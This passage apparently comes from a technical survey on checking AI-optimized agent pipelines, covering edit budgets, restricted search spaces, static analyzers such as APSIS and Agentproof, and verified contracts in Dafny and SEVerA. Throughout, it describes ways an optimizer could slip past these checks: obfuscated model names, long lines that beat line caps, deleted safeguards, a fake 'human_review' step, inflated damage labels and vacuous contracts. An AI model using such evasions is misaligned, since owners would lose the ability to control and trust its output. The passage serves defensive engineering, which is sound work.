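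Scoped edits don't seem to have held the search back much. The settings Cheng and colleagues published for OpenEvolve, one of their three optimizers, allow only scoped edits. OpenEvolve found the best solution in 9 of 20 comparisons, while ShinkaEvolve, set to rewrite the whole file about 30 percent of the time, found it in 8. This is weak evidence because the two programs differ in many other ways. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with scoped edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied designs, after removing from the file any code the optimizer doesn't need.

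### Unrestricted edits with a line budget

The case against all these restrictions is that whoever writes the component list has to guess where the improvements will be. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, argues that preset components and edit types rule out other mechanisms, and that many human-designed steps only make up for weaknesses that newer models may not have. Of the 13 methods Xu compares, six restrict the optimizer to preset components and seven, including Xu's own, let it edit all the code.

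Xu's starting pipeline was one 49-line file with a short prompt, a command-line tool and a loop. A model used it to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running on the same pipeline, then read the complete records of those attempts and rewrote the pipeline's code. After five rounds on fresh tasks, Xu tested the final pipeline on held-out tasks.

The optimizer could change any part of any file in the pipeline. Software outside the pipeline checked only four things:

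1. All changes were inside the pipeline's own folder.
2. The optimizer had changed something besides its notes.
3. The number of added lines was within that round's budget.
4. The new version could complete a run with a mock model.

The budget started at 500 lines and fell to 441, 300, 159 and finally 100. Xu borrowed this schedule from model training, where engineers often shrink the size of each update along a cosine curve. For rounds numbered *t* = 0 to 4, the limit is

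*a*ₜ = 100 + 200 · (1 + cos(π*t*/4)), rounded to a whole number.

Xu introduced the budget after early runs without one. In those runs, the pipeline accumulated patterns that worked only for individual tasks, and the optimizer was still making large edits in the final rounds. In one run, the code grew from 49 to 1,210 lines, and the optimizer added 232 of those in the fourth round alone.

Xu did not test the final setup with and without the budget, so it is uncertain whether the budget solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the early runs, ended with 430 lines in its first budgeted run. But it never came close to the limit, adding 262 lines in the first round and 20 in the last. It also ran at a lower reasoning effort than before, which may explain the smaller edits.

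| Model | Starting score | After five rounds | Change (95% interval) | Lines added in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) | 498 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 60.64 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) | 262 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 496 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 130 |

The two stronger models gained about 5 points (GPT-5.6 Sol's score is an average of three runs). Their pipelines performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which professional engineers built for the same kind of work. This is a good result for a process that started from 49 lines and had no human guidance about what to change.

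The weaker models did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points, which could be chance, and one of its edits attached an extra copy of every tool result to the conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna made its own pipeline much worse. In the first round, it added code that deletes old parts of a long conversation. Tasks then took longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna mistook this for pointless repetition and cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on one benchmark, the pipeline deleted the user's request from the conversation.

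Those three rounds added only 28, 17 and 22 lines, far below their budgets. The model that added the fewest lines in the first round did the most damage, so the number of added lines is a poor measure of how much a candidate changes the pipeline's behavior. A cap on added lines is also easy to evade, because a line can be very long and a prompt of several hundred words may count as one. Xu's rules didn't count deleted lines, so an optimizer could remove a safeguard without using any of its budget. The five budgets add up to 1,500 lines, about thirty times the length of the original program, so they slow the redesign without limiting how far it can eventually go.

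A budget still keeps each change short enough for a person to review, and it may discourage an optimizer from writing a special case for every failed task. Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument for limiting the number of changed lines, and compare the limit to the penalties that keep a model close to its previous version during reinforcement learning.

The experiment gives less support to unrestricted editing than its headline result suggests, because Xu didn't run a version limited to preset components. With unrestricted editing, all four models made much the same repairs. They shortened long outputs, put time limits on commands and trimmed old conversation. An engineer could have included all of these in a preset list. Xu's prompt also suggested adding skills, memory and subagents, but none appeared in the evolved pipelines.

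At least one invention was less predictable, and a designer could easily have left it off the list. In its first run, GPT-5.6 Sol added a final review that clears the conversation and has the model check its result using only the task and the files. In one example, the review found that a government bulletin had later revised a figure, and it corrected an answer that the original pipeline had got wrong.

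Xu's four checks would be far too permissive for the support pipeline, because a candidate with a new tool or a lasting memory would pass them all. GPT-5.6 Sol did add a tool for viewing images. The optimizer was also free to delete the original file's instruction not to cheat, although Xu attached a similar rule to every task from outside the file. Xu acknowledges that an optimizer with this much freedom may remove safety restrictions written into the pipeline, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the pipeline and reviewing the evolved code before use.

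### What a narrow space costs

VeRO's benchmark compares restricted and unrestricted editing more directly. Ursekar and colleagues ran two versions of their optimizer: Default, which could edit the whole pipeline, and Resources-Only, which could change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. They also ran GEPA, the evolutionary prompt optimizer, on the same components as Resources-Only. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimizer model, with three runs per task.

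| Task | Start | Resources-Only | GEPA | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (GAIA) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Math problems (MATH) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Retail customer service | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

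On average, Resources-Only achieved about a third of Default's improvement, but the gap varied greatly between tasks. There was no gap on math, because no optimizer found much to improve. On retail customer service, the closest match to the support pipeline, Resources-Only gained 4 points and Default gained 17, so an owner who allowed only prompt changes there would have missed most of the available improvement.

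On GAIA, GEPA scored 0.21 with the same narrow set of components, almost twice as much as Resources-Only. Much of the apparent performance loss from restricting the components on that task may therefore come from poor search within the set. GEPA gained nothing on retail, so the restriction itself looks like the more likely cause of the loss there.

A wide space also helps only if the optimizer can use it. Claude Code, with the same model but without VeRO's tools, could edit the pipeline's code but averaged 0.53, slightly below Resources-Only. VeRO's own optimizer averaged 0.52 when it used GPT-5.2-Codex. Newer models are generally better optimizers, so a narrow space probably limits them more than it limited the models in these tests.

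A narrower search space sometimes produces better results. When Cheng and colleagues gave their optimizer the internals of the cloud-routing simulator, it wasted rounds tuning irrelevant details. It worked better when given one function to fill in and a few helper classes. On the load-balancing task, access to a library's ready-made operations led to trivial speedups, so Cheng and colleagues recommend restricting such access to push the optimizer toward new algorithms.

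The support shop's owners might reasonably let the optimizer change the order of the steps as well as the prompts, since the retail result suggests that changing prompts alone won't achieve much. Limiting it to prompts would also give only partial protection. An optimizer restricted like Resources-Only could not add the `save_note` step, but it could still write the prompt with the REF line.

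## Static analysis of proposed pipelines

Owners who let the optimizer write code can still inspect each candidate before running it. Static analysis examines a program without running it. It goes further than a schema or an edit region because it tries to determine what the accepted code could do.

### From text to graph

Suppose the support pipeline's optimizer writes this function:

```
def handle(request):
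    kind = classify(request.text)
    order = look_up_order(request.order_number)
    amount = order.price
    if kind == "damaged":
        propose_refund(amount)
    return draft_reply(request.text, order)
```

The checker first parses the text into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts. Here the function contains five statements, and the fourth is an `if` that contains a call to `propose_refund`. Searching the tree finds every such call but does not match the same word in a comment.

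The checker builds two graphs from the tree. The control-flow graph shows the orders in which statements can run. Here, one path goes through the refund and one skips it. The data-flow graph connects each value to the places that use it. In this example, it shows that the refund amount comes from `order.price`, which comes from the order record.

The checker then compares the graphs with patterns, such as "a value reaches `propose_refund` without passing through a step that limits it to 50". This candidate matches because an $80 order could lead to an $80 refund. Writing `amount = min(order.price, 50)` would fix it.

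*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), a research agenda rather than a working tool, suggests three static checks for refund calls. Each call must have a valid form, such as an amount above zero and no larger than the order total. Its arguments must come from real sources, such as an earlier look-up. No path may reach the refund before the pipeline has established that the order exists and the customer has returned the item. This last check would catch a candidate that proposes the refund before looking up the order.

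*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool that marks data from untrusted sources, including model outputs, and follows it to dangerous operations such as `eval`, which runs text as code. The tool also scans for exposed passwords and unsafe settings. Together, these checks found 40 of 42 flaws in the team's own benchmark, with six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose checker, found 10. But AGENT AUDIT follows data only within one function, so it can lose track of a value when the optimizer moves part of the work into a helper function.

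Data-flow analysis can also catch some violations that involve prompts, without interpreting the prompts. For example, a rule could forbid model-written text from reaching any record used by later requests. This rule would flag the hidden memory in the earlier REF prompt, provided the checker was configured with the location where the shop stores its replies. But it would also reject the original pipeline, because its harmless replies follow the same route.

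### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can reduce such errors but can't eliminate them. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The refund cap shows why. Let *P* be any calculation, and consider a candidate that runs *P* and then proposes an $80 refund. The candidate breaks the cap only if *P* finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a candidate breaks the cap could therefore also determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

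A checker that always gives a verdict therefore has to reject some good programs, accept some bad ones, or work only on programs in a restricted language. A sound checker never accepts a violation, so in a general language like Python it has to reject some good programs. For example, if the shop sold nothing for more than $30, the function above would be harmless, but a sound checker without access to the prices would still have to reject it.

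The theorem doesn't prevent a checker from judging most ordinary programs correctly, and it doesn't apply to questions about the text, such as whether a file contains an import statement. Restricted languages also avoid the problem. The schema for the support pipeline allowed only 5,460 sequences of steps, so software could answer any question about the order of steps by checking every sequence.

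### Forbidden and permitted constructs

The simplest static check searches for a list of forbidden constructs. If the owners forbid a model called `giant`, the check can reject any file that contains that name. This candidate gets through:

```
name = "gi" + "ant"
reply = call_model(name, prompt)
```

The owners could add a pattern for joined strings, but the optimizer could also reverse the name, decode it from numbers or read it from a file. A sound list would have to cover every way of producing the name, and Python has unlimited ways to do that. A keyword blocklist failed in a 2026 discovery system.

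The owners could instead allow only constructs on a permitted list. For example, they could require the first argument of `call_model` to be either `"small"` or `"large"`, written out in full, and reject any other way of calling a model. The check would then reject the code above without working out what `name` contains. It would also reject a harmless candidate that stores an approved name in a variable, so the owners would lose some good designs.

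Only a list of permitted constructs can be sound in a language like Python. Showing that every permitted construct preserves the rule, including in combination with the others, is a finite task, whereas writing a list of forbidden constructs requires anticipating everything else a program might contain. In a small, fixed language the two lists can be equivalent, but they differ again as soon as someone adds a feature. A permitted list can still fail if one of its entries is too powerful, such as a function that looks up other functions by name.

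Barke and Murali make a similar distinction for rules about actions. Suppose a rule governs when an agent may answer an email it has read. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers correctly has followed the rule, which doesn't cover passwords. Under what they call a default-restrictive model, the agent may only read and answer emails, so the leak is a violation even if nobody anticipated it.

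*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that searches model-written workflow code for known dangerous patterns, such as database commands built from unchecked input. The gate caught 15 of 20 vulnerable samples and flagged none of 20 harmless ones. When the system rejects code, it returns the error messages to the model and requests another version. This helps the model fix accidental errors, but it also reveals which patterns the gate looks for.

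### APSIS and the loop with no exit

Many faults in a pipeline lie in the connections between steps that each work correctly. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes APSIS, a static analyzer for such faults. General-purpose checkers are poorly suited to finding them because the code that builds a pipeline is a series of ordinary function calls, and the pipeline's structure is not clear until someone works out what those calls build.

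APSIS first translates the pipeline into a common graph, with a separate translator for each of six frameworks. It represents a pipeline as

*W* = (*V*, *E*, Σ, *κ*, *λ*).

*V* is the set of steps, and *E* is the set of connections between them, which can pass data, transfer control or attach a tool. Σ is the set of channels, which are named slots of shared data, each with a rule for merging simultaneous writes. *κ* gives the kind of each step, such as a model-driven agent, a tool, a router or a human checkpoint. *λ* adds behavioral labels that record facts such as whether an input is mandatory or what role a step has.

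The extra information matters because two pipelines with identical connections can behave differently. In an example from Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit, several steps wrote summaries in parallel to one channel that had no merge rule, so one summary could overwrite another. APSIS flagged the problem, and the maintainers added a merge rule.

The analyzer then searches the graph for twelve bug patterns in six groups. The examples here apply them to the support pipeline.

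| Group | What APSIS looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | a step that can't start, or a loop that can't end | drafting and reviewing forever |
| Broken data handoffs | a step that receives the wrong type of data | an order number in place of the order record |
| Misrouted dispatch | a route to a missing step or a dead end | a label "lost" that no route handles |
| Corrupted shared state | conflicting reads and writes | two parallel drafts, one of which disappears |
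| Unwired subflows | a nested pipeline without a required input | a refund routine that never receives the order |
| Role and interrupt violations | a step with excess powers, or a misplaced human approval | a coordinating step that holds the payment tool |

Suppose the optimizer tries to improve the replies by adding a reviewer, and connects the steps like this:

```
start         -> classify
classify      -> look_up_order
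look_up_order -> draft_reply
draft_reply   -> review_reply
review_reply  -> draft_reply
send_reply    -> end
```

The reviewer always returns the reply for another draft, and nothing leads to `send_reply`. The relevant pattern is

report(*C*) ⇐ scc(*C*), ¬bounded(*C*),

where ⇐ means "if". The first condition, scc, requires *C* to be a strongly connected component, a largest possible group of steps in which each can reach all the others. Here `draft_reply` and `review_reply` form such a group. The second requires that *C* has no valid exit. No connection leaves the pair, so APSIS would report it and name the steps involved.

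The evaluator would also expose this fault, but the model calls would cost money until something stopped the run. If only requests about damaged parcels entered the loop, the evaluation tasks might never trigger it. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which a similar loop cost $47,000 on a job that should have cost at most $50.

### Exits that depend on a model

The optimizer could repair the loop by letting the reviewer send the reply after approving it. The graph then has an exit, but the loop would still keep running if the reviewer never approved a reply.

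Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built IAL-Scan to detect this problem. It parses Python files into syntax trees and builds a graph of loops, expensive calls, growing data and possible limits. It determines what controls whether each cycle continues. An exit that depends on a model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a limit on an inner loop if the outer loop can keep restarting it.

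IAL-Scan's static stage flagged 340 possible cases in 6,549 open-source projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded most of them, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of the remaining 74. Seventeen were retry loops without a limit, the kind of fault that could push the support pipeline past its six model calls on difficult requests. The reviewers also found seven real cases that IAL-Scan had missed. All seven came from alerts by two other detectors, so the true number of misses may be higher.

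Filtering with a language model made the results less stable. In three runs on the same projects, the static stage flagged the same 340 cases each time, but the filtered results contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. Owners who want to enforce a limit would do better to use the unfiltered static results and accept more false alarms, especially since the filtering model reads code that an optimizer may have written.

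A counter that limits the number of rounds solves the support pipeline's problem. Classification takes one model call, and each round of drafting and reviewing takes two, so *k* rounds take 1 + 2*k* calls. The cap of six calls therefore allows two rounds. A checker that only looks for a limit would also accept 100 rounds, so the owners need one that calculates the total number of calls.

### How many bugs APSIS finds

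To test APSIS, Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. About three quarters of these bugs depended on behavior that can't be determined from the connections alone. They used the collection to build a benchmark of 135 faulty pipelines, each paired with its repaired version.

APSIS detected 84 percent of the faulty pipelines and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the repaired ones. 91 percent of its alarms were correct, and the median analysis took 0.7 seconds. It found half the bugs using only the patterns that rely on the graph's structure, and the behavioral checks found 46 more.

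| Method | Faulty pipelines detected (%) | Repaired pipelines wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0 | 0 |
| CodeQL, a general-purpose analyzer | 7 | 3 |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graphs | 17 | 6 |
| Three language models as judges | 77 to 88 | 49 to 67 |
| APSIS | 84 | 8 |

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the maintainers had fixed 33 of them by publication. This is good evidence that it helps developers who want to find their own mistakes.

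The 84 percent result is much weaker evidence about enforcement. Chen and colleagues included only bugs that leave a visible trace in the graph, so the figure excludes faults that no graph analysis could detect. They also drew the benchmark from the same collection of reports they used to design the patterns.

The larger problem is that these bugs were accidents. The developers weren't trying to satisfy APSIS, and nobody had already discarded the versions it rejects. If APSIS screened every candidate in an optimizer's loop, the only faulty candidates left would be those with faults it misses, and the optimizer would use them as starting points for later rounds. Repeated attempts would also give the optimizer more chances to produce such faults. The measured recall therefore doesn't show what share of violations APSIS would stop in that loop.

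The twelve patterns are also a list of forbidden shapes, and any such list lets through a bad design that matches none of its rules. For instance, none of the twelve covers an unapproved model. Owners can add new rules in APSIS's pattern language.

### Agentproof's guarantees

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, prove that their checks are sound for the graph they examine. Agentproof extracts a graph from any of four frameworks and runs six structural checks. One catches the loop with no exit by requiring

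Reach(start) ⊆ RevReach(exits).

The left side is the set of steps that the pipeline can reach from the start, and the right side is the set of steps from which it can reach an exit. In the faulty support pipeline, the start leads to `classify`, `look_up_order`, `draft_reply` and `review_reply`. Only `send_reply` leads to the end, so the check fails. A reviewer with a model-controlled exit would pass the check.

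Agentproof also checks that sensitive tools require human approval. It deletes every human step from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids approval. The same method would work for the refund steps. If the search still reaches `propose_refund` after `look_up_order` is deleted, the pipeline can propose a refund without first looking up the order.

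These searches include paths that may never occur in practice, so they can raise false alarms, but they can't miss a path that is in the graph. They depend on the graph being accurate. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. Xavier and colleagues point out that it might therefore overlook real approval steps, but an optimizer could also name an ordinary model call `human_review` and pass the check.

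Agentproof can also check a rule such as "after a refund, a human review must follow". It turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as steps run, and searches every reachable combination of pipeline step and automaton state. This automaton has three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated. By the published definition, it enters the violated state only if a second refund comes before the review. A pipeline that proposes one refund and ends without a review stays in the waiting state and passes. The proof is correct for the rule as defined, but owners could easily think the rule requires a review after every refund.

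The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 pipelines they had written themselves. It found the structural defects in all five defective ones and checked an artificial graph with 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second. They ran no adversarial tests.

APSIS and Agentproof read the pipeline object built by a framework. In Python frameworks, building that object normally means running the candidate's setup code, so owners should build it in a sandbox and run the analyzer in a separate process. Some frameworks let a pipeline change its own graph during a run, which would invalidate the earlier verdict.

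### An audit of 174 optimized programs

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, audited 174 of the Python controllers that an optimizer, mainly the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written. The controllers run a simulated steel mill that rolls a hot slab thinner over several passes. The researchers did the audit after the search, so the optimizer never had to write code that would pass it.

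The first layer of the audit runs 29 checks on the syntax tree. Some look for forbidden constructs, such as imports and `eval`, and one compares the names in the code with a permitted list. Others look for unprotected divisions, missing return values or outputs outside the allowed range. The second layer, interval analysis, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if the slab is 5 to 110 mm thick and the target is 5 to 15 mm, the remaining reduction is between −10 and 105 mm.

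None of the 174 controllers produced an error, but many produced warnings. For 55 percent, interval analysis couldn't confirm that the requested reduction stayed in range, and 45 percent contained an unprotected division. A gate that rejected any controller with a warning would have discarded more than half of them, including the highest-scoring one, which had three warnings. The permitted-names check caused some of the false alarms because it didn't recognize helper functions the optimizer had defined inside a controller.

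The highest-scoring controller had a serious fault that the audit missed. In 5 of 42 test conditions outside the range used in the search, it never finished the job. In one of them, the target thickness was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining reduction was 0.000015 mm over the mill's 3.4 mm limit, so the controller's finishing rule did not apply. Another rule set the next reduction to 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm. The slab's thickness therefore stayed the same, and the controller repeated the command until time ran out.

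Searching the controller's code for a loop wouldn't have revealed the repetition, which came from the interaction between the controller and the mill. The audit's formal proofs of safety didn't cover it either. Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line requirement would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must request at least 1 mm. They added this idea only after seeing the failure.

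The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so they suggest running it on every candidate during the search. The checker would then need more testing, since an early version of the interval analysis crashed on two controllers. The optimizer must also treat a crash as a rejection, or any code that crashes the checker will get through.

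## Proving that a candidate meets a specification

A one-line requirement would have exposed the steel-mill controller that never finished its job. When owners can write such a requirement exactly, they can demand a proof that a candidate meets it on every input, including untested ones. This approach, unlike a search for known faults such as APSIS, rejects a candidate unless the verifier can prove that it meets the requirement.

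### Preconditions and postconditions

A contract for a program has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition is a condition that its output must meet. Suppose the support pipeline's optimizer has to write the function that decides a refund in whole dollars. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the owners could write this contract:

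```
method decide_refund(request: string, price: int)
    returns (amount: int)
  requires price >= 0
  ensures 0 <= amount <= 50
  ensures amount <= price
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The optimizer writes the code that goes underneath. If Φ is the precondition, Ψ the postcondition and *f* the program, then *f* satisfies the contract when

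∀*x*: Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

In words, whenever an input *x* meets the precondition, the output *f*(*x*) meets the postcondition. The program may do anything with an input that fails the precondition, such as a negative price, so an owner who makes the precondition too narrow leaves real inputs uncovered.

Dafny checks a program against its contract without running it. As Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) explain in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, the verifier turns both into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. Loops usually need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If the solver can't finish a proof in time, the program fails the check. Dafny therefore rejects some programs that meet their contracts, as any sound check of unrestricted code must.

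### SEVerA's constrained search

Nobody can prove what a language model will write. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid the problem by proving facts about the code around each model call. They define the optimizer's task as

*f*\* = arg max over *f* of (1/|*D*|) Σ *R*(*x*, *y*, *f*(*x*)), subject to ∀*x*: Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

*D* is a set of training examples, each with an input *x* and, where available, a correct answer *y*. *R* is the reward for the pipeline's output. The optimizer maximizes the average reward on the training examples, but the constraint applies to every valid input. VeRO's formula included a permitted space but no method for deciding which candidates belonged to it. In SEVerA, a candidate belongs to the permitted space if the verifier can prove that it satisfies the contract.

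The search has four stages:

1. Ideation. The optimizer designs guarded model calls for the task. Each one has its own local contract, a program that writes the prompt, and a fallback program that uses no model.
2. Search. The optimizer writes a pipeline in a restricted subset of Dafny, where it can reach a model only through a guarded call.
3. Verification. Dafny checks the fallbacks against the local contracts and the whole pipeline against the main contract. If a proof fails, the optimizer receives the error and tries again.
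4. Learning. If the model's weights are accessible, SEVerA fine-tunes them to raise the reward and to satisfy the local contracts more often.

SEVerA repeats the process within a fixed budget and returns the verified pipeline with the highest training reward. Users write the main contract, and the optimizer writes the local ones. The optimizer can't loosen the main contract by making a local one too weak, because Dafny then couldn't prove that the whole pipeline complies.

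### A guarded model call

For the refund function, a guarded call could work like this:

```
repeat up to 5 times:
    amount = the model's proposal, given any earlier error
    if 0 <= amount <= 50 and amount <= price:
        return amount
return 0
```

Suppose a customer who paid $30 claims that the shop promised $80. If the model proposes $80, the check fails, and the next prompt includes the conditions that the proposal broke. If the model then proposes $30, the function returns that amount. After five failures, the function returns the fallback value of 0, which Dafny has already proved acceptable for any nonnegative price.

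The function returns either a value that has just passed the check or the fallback's value, and both satisfy the contract whatever the model's parameters are. The guarantee therefore holds after fine-tuning, and would hold even if a hostile customer message took over the model. It doesn't depend on keeping the contract secret, since SEVerA shows the optimizer all of it.

The soundness theorem covers the whole pipeline. If SEVerA returns a pipeline *f*\*, then

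φ ⇒ ∀*x*: (Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*\*(*x*))).

Here φ stands for the axioms, which are the users' claims about the library functions the pipeline calls. If an axiom is false, the theorem guarantees nothing. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that library functions always terminate and are pure, meaning they have no side effects and return the same output for the same input. For the guard to work, the software must be able to evaluate the local contract for a single output, so the contract can't contain a "for all" statement.

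The proof has to cover every parameter setting, so the verifier also rejects pipelines that comply under only some settings. In one SEVerA task, the optimizer had to recover a formula from noisy data, and the contract required the output to be at least √*x* whenever *x* was 1 or more. One candidate computed *ax* + *b*, with neural networks choosing *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. It failed verification because it would violate the contract if both values were 0, even though it would meet the contract if both were 1.

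### Scores, retries and running costs

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on several kinds of task. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the pipeline had to add invariants and other proof hints to a Dafny program without changing the program itself. In GSM-Symbolic, it had to write a mathematical expression that answered a word problem, and the contract required only valid syntax. In τ²-bench, it handled simulated customer-service conversations, and every tool call had to comply with policies such as refund rules.

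| Task | Best baseline (%) | SEVerA without constraints (%) | SEVerA (%) | Answers from the fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 | 84.8 | 97.0 | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | 81.6 | 79.2 | 89.1 | 7.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7 | – | 66.0 | 2.1 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 21.6 |

The full system violated no constraints on any of these tasks. When run without the constraints, it violated them in 5.1 percent of cases on HumanEvalDafny and 25.5 percent on the airline tasks. The same checkers decide what the guard accepts and what counts as a violation, so the absence of violations is good evidence that the guard works as designed, but not that the contracts were the right ones.

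More surprisingly, the constraints raised the scores. Banerjee and colleagues argue that ruling out shortcuts pushes the search toward better pipelines. The fallbacks can't explain the improvement, since alone they scored at most 5.4 percent on every task except DafnyBench. Feedback from failed checks seems to matter a lot. When the researchers kept the retries on HumanEvalDafny but stopped telling the model what had gone wrong, the score fell from 97.0 to 88.8 percent, close to the baseline.

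Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The GSM-Symbolic baseline, CRANE, restricts the model's output to a grammar as it writes, while SEVerA's 66.0 percent includes fine-tuning on 50 problems. Without fine-tuning, SEVerA scored 53.2 percent. The test sets were also small. Only 38 airline conversations remained after the training tasks and prompt examples were removed, so SEVerA's lead there is five conversations.

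A theorem in the same paper shows that contracts needn't lower performance on the training examples if three conditions hold. A compliant fallback must exist, the software must be able to evaluate the contract on each output, and the reward must rank every compliant output above every violating one. Some compliant pipeline then scores at least as well on those examples as the unguarded model, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will find it.

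On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA took 18.2 seconds and about 5,000 tokens per program, compared with 16.1 seconds and 4,100 tokens for the best baseline. On the airline tasks it was faster than the baseline. The search was limited to ten iterations and found a compliant pipeline for every task in the table. It also succeeded on 33 of 35 formula-recovery problems. The published results don't include the number of programs that Dafny rejected during the search, so it is unclear how much time and how many tokens went to failed proofs.

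Averages also don't show the worst case. The published HumanEvalDafny pipeline can make five guarded calls with up to five attempts each, or up to 25 model calls in total. A support pipeline built the same way could far exceed its limit of six model calls and still pass verification. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts don't cover resource use, so the owners would need a separate limit on calls.

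### What the refund contract leaves open

This one-line body satisfies the refund contract:

```
amount := if price < 50 then price else 50;
```

A refund function can satisfy the contract without reading the request. It could refund $50 to every customer who paid at least that much and the full price to everyone else, or it could always return 0. The contract prevents overpayment, but only the reward can favor a sensible policy between these extremes.

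SEVerA's own contracts are similarly permissive. In GSM-Symbolic, "0" is a valid expression, so a pipeline that answered every problem with "0" would never break the contract. In τ²-bench, the fallback transfers the customer to a human, and one axiom states that this always complies with the policy. A pipeline that transferred every customer would therefore count as fully compliant.

The owners could tighten the refund contract by adding an input called `damaged` and another condition:

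```
  ensures !damaged ==> amount == 0
```

Now only customers whose parcels are labeled `damaged` can get a refund. A model assigns that label in the classification step, based on the customer's message. If the optimizer rewords that step's prompt so that the model labels more parcels as damaged, refunds increase and the proof still holds. To prevent this, the owners would need evidence of damage from outside the pipeline, such as a courier's report.

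The contract also applies to each call separately. A customer who paid $60 could make two requests and receive $50 each time, unless the contract accounts for earlier refunds. Neither the contract nor the schema prevents a reply that promises $80.

### When the specification is wrong

Researchers have found many more of these gaps in specifications that language models wrote. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

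They also measured how often verified programs fail. Their own system writes specifications and programs in Dafny and translates the programs into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to simple programming problems, 124 (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests. On harder contest problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, but errors in the translation or the tests could also be responsible.

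A second experiment shows that a program can be "verified" even when very little has been proved about it. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating verified Python code, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of its solutions to a standard set of problems. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that the program terminates. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form. The result therefore shows that counts of verified programs can mislead, but it isn't evidence that the model was trying to cheat.

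Owners can test a contract before they give it to an optimizer. One method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied four checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 contest solutions that had already passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 passed all four. The support pipeline's owners could try the same idea by hand by testing their original contract on a $50 refund for a parcel that arrived undamaged and on time. The contract would accept the refund, which would show them that it was incomplete.

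Letting a model write the main contract adds another risk, because the contract may accept a wrong program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models written requirements together with C programs, many of which were wrong, and asked for specifications. Some specifications were too weak to expose the bug and others copied the program's mistake, so the wrong program passed verification in both cases. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

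An optimizer that earns a reward for successful proofs would also have an incentive to write weak contracts. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for trivial ones such as `ensures true`. Without that rule, a model could score higher with a meaningless contract that verifies than with a useful one that doesn't. Models can still help draft contracts. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. But the owners should approve the main contract themselves and keep it on the trusted side.

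### Models that changed the program

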